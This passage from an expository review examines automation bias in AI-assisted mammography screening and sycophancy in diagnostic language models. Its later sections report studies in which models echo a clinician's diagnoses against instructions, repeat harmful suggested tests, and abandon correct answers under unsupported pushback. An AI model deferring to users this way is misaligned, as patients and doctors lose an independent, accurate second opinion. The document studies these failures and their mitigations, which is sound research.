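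This result is hard to interpret because the heatmap session came last for every radiologist. By then they had seen each mammogram twice and had worked with an AI that was wrong in at least 30% of cases. They may have remembered some images or learned to distrust the recommendations. Either would have reduced their errors even if the heatmaps had no effect. To separate these effects from that of the heatmaps, half of the radiologists would have had to use the heatmaps before using the AI without them.

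The size of the effect is also in some doubt. AuntMinnieEurope reports adjusted odds ratios of 0.56 for AI-first cases and 0.61 for AI-second cases. The raw counts give about 0.38 and 0.41, a considerably larger reduction. The researchers' statistical model may have allowed for other differences between the sessions, but "cut by half" is probably generous.

The way the researchers created the errors could also have made the heatmaps seem more useful than they are. They shifted the recommended category after the AI had analysed the image. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would sometimes have conflicted with the shifted category and revealed the error. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may look consistent with the wrong answer. If the AI has overlooked a cancer, the heatmap may not highlight it.

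Explanations can help a reviewer find a model's mistakes, but other experiments show that they can also make those mistakes more convincing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. They also cite a study in which a language model's written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

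### A language model as first or second opinion

The order seems to matter little for average accuracy when doctors use a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's assessment before making their own, and the other saw it afterwards. In both groups, the model then summarised where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences. They compared the results with those of clinicians using conventional resources.

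| How the clinicians worked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's opinion first | 85% |
| Clinician's opinion first | 82% |
| Conventional resources only | 75% |

Both groups with the model did better than clinicians without it. The clinicians who answered before seeing the model's answer did 3 points worse than those who saw it first, but with only 70 clinicians in the trial, that gap could easily be chance. Bokov and colleagues point out that the trial also did not show that clinicians working with the model did better than the model alone.

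This is weak evidence against forming an opinion first because, as with the mammography averages, a good overall score can hide harm on the cases the AI gets wrong. Comparing the groups on those cases alone would show which order made clinicians more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

The trial also differs from the mammography experiments because the model had access to the clinician's assessment. When the model answered second, it often repeated the clinician's diagnoses despite instructions to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A summary of disagreements is less useful if the model has already copied the clinician's answer.

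### Protecting the decision and keeping a record

People recommend that reviewers record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Doing so might make the reviewer less likely to accept wrong advice. It also lets others see what the reviewer thought before the AI had any influence.

The evidence that reading the mammogram first protects the final decision is weak. Pesapane's radiologists abandoned correct opinions when they read first about as often as they followed wrong advice when they saw the AI's answer first. Kunar's volunteers did not find significantly more of the unmarked cancers when they answered before seeing the computer's marks, and they missed more of the correctly marked ones. Making people stick more firmly to their first answer would not solve this, because they would also reject more correct advice.

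The case for recording the radiologist's first opinion is stronger because it holds even when the radiologist defers to the AI. When radiologists in Pesapane's study read the mammogram before seeing the AI's answer, a colleague who compared their first and final opinions could have found all 61 harmful changes made without heatmaps. When they saw the AI's answer first, the 65 readings that followed wrong advice would have looked like ordinary agreement with the AI.

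Checking every change can take little work. In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, a third person would have had to recheck only 168 dropped suspicions for a chance to catch the 57 in women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a much smaller share of the dropped suspicions would be in women with cancer, but readers would also raise fewer suspicions.

A record can also help show why reviewers change their minds. Cîrlig and colleagues asked radiology residents why they revised a reading after seeing the AI's output. Residents who changed the BI-RADS category were fairly evenly divided between saying that the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked and saying that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and finds a new abnormality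 has checked the AI's claim, but one who only feels more confident may not have.

AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer routine might have readers first interpret the mammogram without AI, write down their opinion before seeing the AI's, and train on cases where the two disagreed. The written opinion is useful only if readers can't change it afterwards and somebody looks at it. If the AI is a language model, it also shouldn't be given the reader's opinion until it has produced its own answer.

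Even a carefully kept record depends on the quality of the first reading. If readers search less thoroughly because they expect the computer to catch what they miss, as Du-Crow's eye-tracking results suggest, the record will not show what they would have found alone. Nor will it reveal a cancer that both the reader and the computer missed, since the reader had no reason to change the first opinion. When a reader does change an opinion, someone has to check the record to notice. In screening programmes that keep the two readings separate until arbitration, by contrast, a disagreement automatically goes to another person.

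## Screening programmes in which the AI reads separately

In screening programmes, AI can read mammograms separately, and its disagreements with a radiologist can go to another person, just as when two radiologists disagree. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, describes three roles for AI in programmes with double reading. It can act as a second reader, determine how many people read each mammogram, or only mark the images. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have tried these roles, sometimes in combination. They differ most in when the radiologist learns the AI's result.

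### AI as one of two readers

The ScreenTrustCAD study ran in 2021 and 2022 at a Stockholm hospital. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and neither could see the other's verdict or the AI's. Lunit's software analysed the same images and flagged those above a fixed score. If either radiologist or the software flagged a mammogram, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman. Radiologists did not see the AI's score or the area it had outlined until this meeting.

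Because the AI's output could not affect the first readings, the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

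With AI in place of the second radiologist, the hospital would have needed half as many first readings and about 16 more meetings for every 1,000 women. It would have found a net 11 more cancers, an increase of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but the hospital would have missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged.

The AI failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers. All 23 still reached a meeting, because at least one radiologist had flagged them without knowing that the AI had not. Taib's readers, who could see the output of software from the same company, overlooked many of the cancers it had missed. In Stockholm, the AI's output couldn't mislead the radiologists in this way before the meeting. The 269 cancers don't include any that both radiologists and the AI missed, so the trial can't yet show how many of those there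 were.

The figures for one radiologist and AI are also partly hypothetical. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the people at the meetings knew both verdicts, even when the researchers counted only one. A radiologist who was the only human reader might search more carefully because no colleague would check the mammogram, or less carefully because the AI would.

### What the meetings did with the AI's flags

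Separate readings preserve disagreements between the AI and the radiologists, but someone still has to settle them. That person can dismiss the AI's correct flags or accept its wrong ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI flagged 1,898 mammograms that both radiologists had passed. The meetings held to settle these disagreements recalled 87 of the women, 19 of whom had cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of 54,991 women in the trial. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

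| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 10 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

Reviewers at the meetings recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged by the AI alone, although the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The reviewers seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. They also recalled most of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, but 39 out of 40 of these recalls were false alarms.

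Dembrower and colleagues think the meetings leaned towards dismissing AI-only flags because they knew that two colleagues had already passed the images, which is a sensible reason for some doubt. AuntMinnie also reports another explanation, that these mammograms had less obvious signs of cancer, so the radiologists could not confirm what the AI had flagged. Whether the meetings were too dismissive depends on how many of the other 1,811 women later developed cancer, which the researchers plan to check in a follow-up.

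A Scottish evaluation called GEMINI found almost the same recall rate with different software. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women whose readers and arbitrators did not see the AI's result during routine screening. The programme released the result only in the 1,345 cases where the AI had suggested recall and the routine process had not. Reviewers looked at these cases again, recalled 55 of the women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found in routine screening. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) had already tested this arrangement in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*.

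The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. When they took one to two minutes, they recalled 17%. An obviously harmless spot takes less time to dismiss, so these figures don't show that the reviewers were careless. The most common reason for dismissing a case was no notable change since the woman's last mammogram (54% of dismissals), followed by benign features in the area the AI had marked (30%).

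*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had enough follow-up to check such dismissals. The study used old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the original second reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases under each centre's rules. Over 39 months, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer, some of them between screenings or at the next one.

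After arbitration, the first reader and the AI together did about as well as two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% compared with 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% compared with 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because many of the cancers were found long after the mammogram. The number of human readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

The arbitrators discarded most of the AI's early warnings. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9% were still due for recall after arbitration. For cancers found at the next screening, the share fell from 34% to 8%. In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. They had good reason to be strict, since by the paper's figures arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms in the AI group. It also dismissed about 117 cancers, one for every 33 false alarms removed.

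Some of the 93 dismissals were also less mistaken than they look. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI recommended recall but did not mark the cancer correctly, so arbitrators who judged the marked spot harmless were right about that spot. In the other 48, the AI marked a cancer, sometimes along with other places.

Even a correctly placed mark may not persuade a careful reader. The Norwegian study *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 cancers that had appeared between screenings after the AI gave the earlier mammogram its highest score. The AI had marked the right place in 93 cases. Expert reviewers who re-examined those 93 found nothing abnormal in 37 and only non-specific signs in another 31. To catch many of these cancers, an arbitrator would have had to trust the AI without seeing what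 it had detected, and would therefore also have accepted many more of its false alarms.

### When both readers see the AI

Double reading protects much less when both readers see the same AI output. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers dropped many correct suspicions when they used AI. The study included the full process of two readings and a consensus meeting. The second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict, but both could see the AI's marks and scores.

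Without AI, at least one reader flagged 318 of the 379 cancers, and the meetings recalled 307. With AI, the readers flagged 295 and the meetings recalled 284. The AI session lost 39 cancers and gained 16, a net loss of 23. The meetings rejected 11 cancers in each session, so the entire net loss occurred before they began. A meeting can't correct a miss when neither reader flags the cancer, because nobody brings the case to the meeting.

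After seeing the AI's output, the readers were most likely to drop cases with subtle signs. One reader dropped 29% of the cases with a distortion in the pattern of breast tissue and the other dropped 17%, while both dropped only 8% of those with calcium specks. Most of these changes were correct, and the session with AI had 71 fewer false recalls. But the two readers' errors were not independent, even though they were blinded to each other, because the same software influenced both.

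### AI that sorts mammograms by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial deliberately gave AI more influence over the readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Transpara, the AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scoring 10. Readers could see the score from the start, in their worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their reading. They could send difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

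The trial randomly assigned women to this process or to double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
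| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The process with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but this difference could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial still met its main aim of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI.

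The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%, because radiologists found more cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Finding those cancers earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

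MASAI is strong evidence that this way of working with AI is at least as good as the double reading it replaced, but that double reading wasn't fully independent. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, notes that it was unblinded, and unblinded second readers in England and the Netherlands had deferred to the first reader.

The radiologists in the AI group weren't meant to be independent of the AI either. Hernström and colleagues explain that the visible scores were there to "introduce a beneficial bias". A low score was supposed to reduce false alarms, and a high score to reduce missed cancers. Readers didn't see the marks until the end, so the marks couldn't influence their search, but the score still could.

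The readers did not follow high scores automatically. They were told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of the 655 women in this group. This result doesn't show how readers behave in the more dangerous case, when a cancer gets a low score. A single radiologist then reads the mammogram, already knowing that the AI rates it as low risk, with no second reader to disagree.

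The trial's totals can't show how often this radiologist missed a visible cancer. To find out, researchers would have to compare how readers judged low-scoring cancers with and without knowing the score, but nobody ran the AI on the other group's mammograms during the trial.

Readers may also have come to rely on the AI more as the trial went on. Conti reports that among roughly the first 80,000 women, readers found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a gain of 20%. That leaves 94 and 59 for the remaining women, a gain of nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing experience, and perhaps growing trust, explain the increase, though it could be chance. More trust would help readers accept correct marks but would also make a wrongly low score more dangerous.

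### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In Germany, the PRAIM study let the radiologist decide first when using AI. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either found something suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist. Each radiologist chose, case by case, whether to use viewing software with AI. Radiologists who chose other software did not see the AI's results in it.

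The software, made by Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they read the images. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but alerted the radiologist only if they judged one of these mammograms normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 women, and neither did for the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group, and 37.4 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.3. The adjustment matters because women weren't assigned to the groups at random. Some radiologists used the AI software to read mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the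 detection rate per 1,000 was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 compared with 38.4. The conclusion that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

The alerts provide more direct evidence:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
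| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was due for recall after discussion | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, but the other radiologist may have flagged some independently. Radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they knew an alert would follow if they overlooked something obvious, in which case they would have found a few of the cancers without AI.

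About 24% of the German alerts led to a recall, compared with under 5% of the AI-only flags in Stockholm and Scotland. One reason for the difference is that the German alerts were rarer and so more likely to be right. The AI flagged 1.5% of mammograms in Germany, nearly 6% in Stockholm and almost 15% in Scotland. The German alerts also often came after only one radiologist, rather than two, had passed the images.

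The alert appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination normal, so it can't lead them to give up a correct suspicion, which was the main harm in Al-Bazzaz's study. If the AI misses a cancer that the radiologist has already flagged, no alert appears and the radiologist carries on. The alerts can cause false alarms, but they led to only 337 unnecessary recalls among 260,739 women.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than they accepted. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Two to three years of follow-up should show whether the radiologists were right to overrule the AI.

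### What the "normal" tag did

The tag is a greater threat to independent reading than the alert because radiologists see it first. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls. Their data can be used to test roughly whether the tag also led to missed cancers, since the software analysed every mammogram, including those that both radiologists read without it.

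| Women whose mammograms the AI tagged normal | AI group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Had a biopsy, per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Had a cancer found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

The AI group's readers found 20 cancers among these women, compared with the 36 they would have found at the other group's rate. One would expect such a shortfall if the tag made radiologists overlook cancers, and the difference of 16 is on the edge of statistical significance. Even if deference caused the whole shortfall, the alerts helped radiologists find far more cancers than the tags led them to miss.

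The rest of the table fits deference less well. If the tag had made readers less suspicious, they should have sent fewer of these women to discussion and recalled fewer, but they did neither. The groups also weren't fully comparable. Some radiologists had seen the tag in the worklist before switching to their usual software, so the other group was not entirely free of its influence. Discussing a case was easier when both readers had used the same software, so a radiologist who noticed something suspicious in a tagged image may have switched before submitting the report. That would have moved cancers into the other group even if the tag had no effect on anyone's judgment.

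### How sorting changes what readers expect

A tag or a risk score tells readers how many cancers to expect before they look. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal and 1 in 70 of the others. Readers who know which pile they are reading have good reason to treat the same ambiguous spot differently. The calculation is

odds of cancer after seeing the spot = odds before × likelihood ratio

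The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a spot is in women with cancer than in healthy women. If the ratio is 100, the chance of cancer is about 1.7% for a woman in the normal pile and 59% for a woman in the other pile. A reader who recalled women with at least a 5% chance of cancer would recall only the woman in the other pile.

Having the AI sort the scans works well as long as it sorts them correctly. But a cancer that the AI misses ends up in the normal pile, where the reader needs much stronger evidence to recall anyone. The AI's mistake therefore makes the reader more likely to miss the cancer too, even if the software places no marks and the reader never consciously defers to it.

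Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think such expectations help explain why their readers, working without AI, recalled women more readily than the original radiologists had. Half the women in the set had cancer, and the researchers suspect that the readers gradually noticed this. It may also have mattered that the original radiologists knew about any symptoms the women had reported and that their decisions had real consequences.

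Expectations can also affect how long a reader keeps looking. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Part of this difference must come from the images, since a clearly normal mammogram has less to examine. The study also has no reading times for radiologists who worked without the tags, for comparison. Staying alert while reading mammograms tagged normal would be hard in any case. At their average of 39 seconds each (a few long readings pull it above the median), a radiologist would read for about 63 hours for each cancer that screening found among them.

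Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the mammograms tagged normal, radiologists would have 57% fewer mammograms to read and would recall 15% fewer women than without AI. The gain in cancer detection would shrink only from 17.6% to 16.7%. On these figures, human reading of the mammograms tagged normal adds very little. They may contain almost no visible cancers, or readers who expect none may overlook some that are there. Counting the interval cancers among the women whose mammograms were tagged normal, and checking which were visible on the earlier images, would help to distinguish these explanations.

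## Diagnostic models that repeat the doctor's opinion

A doctor who consults a language model may type in her own suspicions along with the case, unlike a radiologist using mammography AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those suspicions change the model's answer.

The study tested models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking for a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, such as tests. Each model answered each case once on its own, once with good reasoning from a doctor, and once with misleading reasoning from a doctor. The good reasoning came from the journal's published discussion and included the correct diagnosis among several plausible ones. The misleading version omitted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps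 with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Lopez and colleagues tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They ran every case 20 times in each condition. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Whenever a model received a doctor's reasoning, the researchers also instructed it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

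### How to measure echoing

A doctor and a model can reach the same diagnosis separately, so agreement alone doesn't show echoing. Lopez and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap that was there anyway:

echoing = share of the doctor's items in the model's answer after seeing them − share in its answer without seeing them

Suppose a doctor lists five diagnoses. If the model names two of them when working alone and four after seeing the list, the overlap rises from 40% to 80%. Echoing is the increase, 40 percentage points.

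The table shows how often a model's answer shared at least three items with the doctor's. The last two rows use notes that real clinicians wrote during the trial by Everett and colleagues, and only GPT-4o answered those cases.

| Answers sharing at least three items with the doctor's | Model alone | After seeing the doctor's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, journal cases | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Next steps, journal cases | 20.3% | 53.8% |
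| Diagnoses, real clinicians' notes | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Next steps, real clinicians' notes | 12.6% | 75.2% |

GPT-4o is an old model and one of the worst for echoing the doctor, so the last two rows are probably not typical. On the journal cases, the average overlap in diagnoses rose by 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro with little reasoning and by 48.5 points for a version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering.

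### What the doctor's list does to accuracy

Good reasoning made every configuration more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 points on average. Misleading reasoning lowered that likelihood by an average of 5.4 points, with effects ranging from a 0.2-point gain for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to a 29.8-point loss for GPT-4o. The loss was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

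The 20.4-point gain doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because the correct diagnosis was on the doctor's list and a model could copy it. The loss is more surprising, because the misleading doctor only left out the correct diagnosis and never argued against it or for a wrong one. One possible reason is that a model that filled most of its three to seven places with the doctor's suggestions had fewer left for its own. The omission may also have worked as a sign that there was nothing to find, like a missing mark on a mammogram.

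A doctor who wants a second opinion may therefore just get her own back if she gives it to the model first. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user will be misled if she treats such an answer as independent evidence. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's diagnoses before entering the doctor's, at least for the models that repeat the doctor's opinion most.

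### Echoing and justified updating

A good doctor's opinion is evidence, and a model that ignored it would often do worse. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model copying the doctor's list and how much from using it to reason better.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They ask the model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third person, and with the same opinion from the user. Only the extra shift when the opinion comes from the user counts as sycophancy. Lopez and colleagues had no such comparison, because every list came from the doctor using the model.

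A similar comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggests that pleasing the user is not the main reason models agree. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly, and varied who made it. The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, far more often than either. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give an unsupported opinion too much weight through the same process that lets them learn from good information.

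Making a model less likely to defer to the user may also make it less likely to follow reliable sources. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them in 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also didn't follow most of the good advice. Instructions that warned models only about agreeing with the user also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

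When a model gives an expert's opinion exactly the right weight, its answer improves but is no longer independent of her opinion. If she then reviews that answer and treats the model's agreement as separate evidence, she counts her own opinion twice.

### Harmful suggestions and three safeguards

Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading doctor's next steps as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these the models repeated. The table gives averages across the 21 configurations.

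| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 77.8% of the steps that could cause death, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 27 such steps, so these figures are rough.

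The last column shows what would remain after a majority vote, in which a hospital runs the model 20 times and keeps only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. Lopez and colleagues report that this removes 58% to 84% of the harmful steps, depending on severity. The true benefit is smaller, because the middle column counts every step that appears in any of the 20 runs, while a doctor who asks once sees only one answer. A step that appears in 6 of the 20 runs counts fully, although a single answer would include it only 30% of the time. The vote also removed about a fifth of the good doctor's helpful steps, and it can't remove a suggestion that a model repeats consistently, as GPT-4o did with 29.6% of the steps that could cause death.

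Some models lost less accuracy to misleading input when they reasoned more before answering. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern.

The simplest safeguard was a sentence in which the doctor said she was not confident in her reasoning. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models, and separately tested an instruction describing the doctor as inexperienced. With misleading input, GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%, and either prompt recovered the loss. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from occasionally repeating the most dangerous steps.

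A doctor who is wrong may not feel uncertain, so relying on doctors to say when they are unsure would miss some of the worst cases. Software could instead add the statement of uncertainty to every note. The experiment suggests that this would do little harm, because the models still benefited just as much from good reasoning. Shapira and colleagues' trade-off would predict a worse result. The difference may be that a model can check a suggested diagnosis against a detailed case but has little information for checking a bare claim about an exam question.

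### When the doctor disputes the answer

Asking the model first keeps its initial answer independent, but the doctor may then dispute it. Lopez and colleagues had models choose a single diagnosis, then presented a doctor's argument for a different one. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right.

The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the model's change of answer supports the conclusion that the doctor is right.

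| Model | Switched to the doctor's correct diagnosis | Switched to the doctor's wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about a diagnosis, with a 50% chance that the doctor is right and a 50% chance that the model is. If GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's diagnosis, the chance that the doctor is right rises to only 51%. If GPT-5 with high reasoning switches, the chance rises to about 81%. But GPT-5 with high reasoning also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct diagnoses that doctors argued for.

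A model can raise this ratio just by giving way less often, without getting better at recognising when the doctor is right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong. From the table, GPT-5 has a d′ of about 1.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with high reasoning. By this measure, more reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to give way but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the two versions got different cases right and wrong at the start.

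Basta and colleagues challenged seven models on exam questions that each model had consistently answered either correctly or incorrectly. They used d′ to measure how well each model distinguished correct challenges from wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and accepted wrong challenges in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 accepted them in at least 96%. The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if the user's argument held up under a fresh check. When users claimed authority, Llama accepted 11% of wrong challenges, down from 97%, but also only 38% of correct ones, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also accepted fewer challenges of both kinds, and its d′ did not improve.

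### What makes a mistaken doctor persuasive

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 308 medical exam questions to test whether GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 would change their answers when a doctor disagreed. An explanation mattered much more than the doctor's seniority. When a doctor told GPT-4o that it was wrong and named another answer, it abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers. Adding that the doctor was senior raised this to 3.8%, while adding a plausible but invented explanation instead raised it to 31.2%. When the doctor gave a valid explanation, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers.

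GPT-4o also deferred more often when more physicians disagreed with it. It gave up 1.4% of its correct answers when one physician favoured a particular wrong answer and 22.0% when three did. Saying that a clinical guideline supported the original answer cut the 22.0% to 0.7%, although the model could not check that the guideline existed.

The model's stated confidence would not have helped the doctor spot its errors. In one test, the prompt described a physician who had been right in all nine previous cases, and GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost the same for wrong answers (91.5 out of 100) as for correct ones (92.0).

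GPT-4o gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses on the journal cases used by Lopez and colleagues, but at most about 39% of its correct answers on the exam questions in this study, even when a senior doctor supplied an explanation. The exam questions had clearer answers, and the journal cases were chosen for their difficulty. These rates depend heavily on the cases, so a hospital can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own patients.

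### Challenges that contain no argument

A reviewer might test a model's answer by expressing doubt and seeing whether the model changes its answer. In Jittham's experiment with 200 hotel reviews, asking "Are you sure?" and telling the model to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of answers, fewer than when the user said the opposite was true.

Doubt had a larger effect on diagnoses in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient then pushed back for three turns without giving new medical information. Some patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis, and others only expressed mild doubt.

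Models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. In another 19.5%, they moved to a third diagnosis that the patient had not mentioned. When the patient expressed only mild doubt, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations, more often than with most kinds of patient who named a disease. This may be partly because doubt gives the model no specific claim to check and reject.

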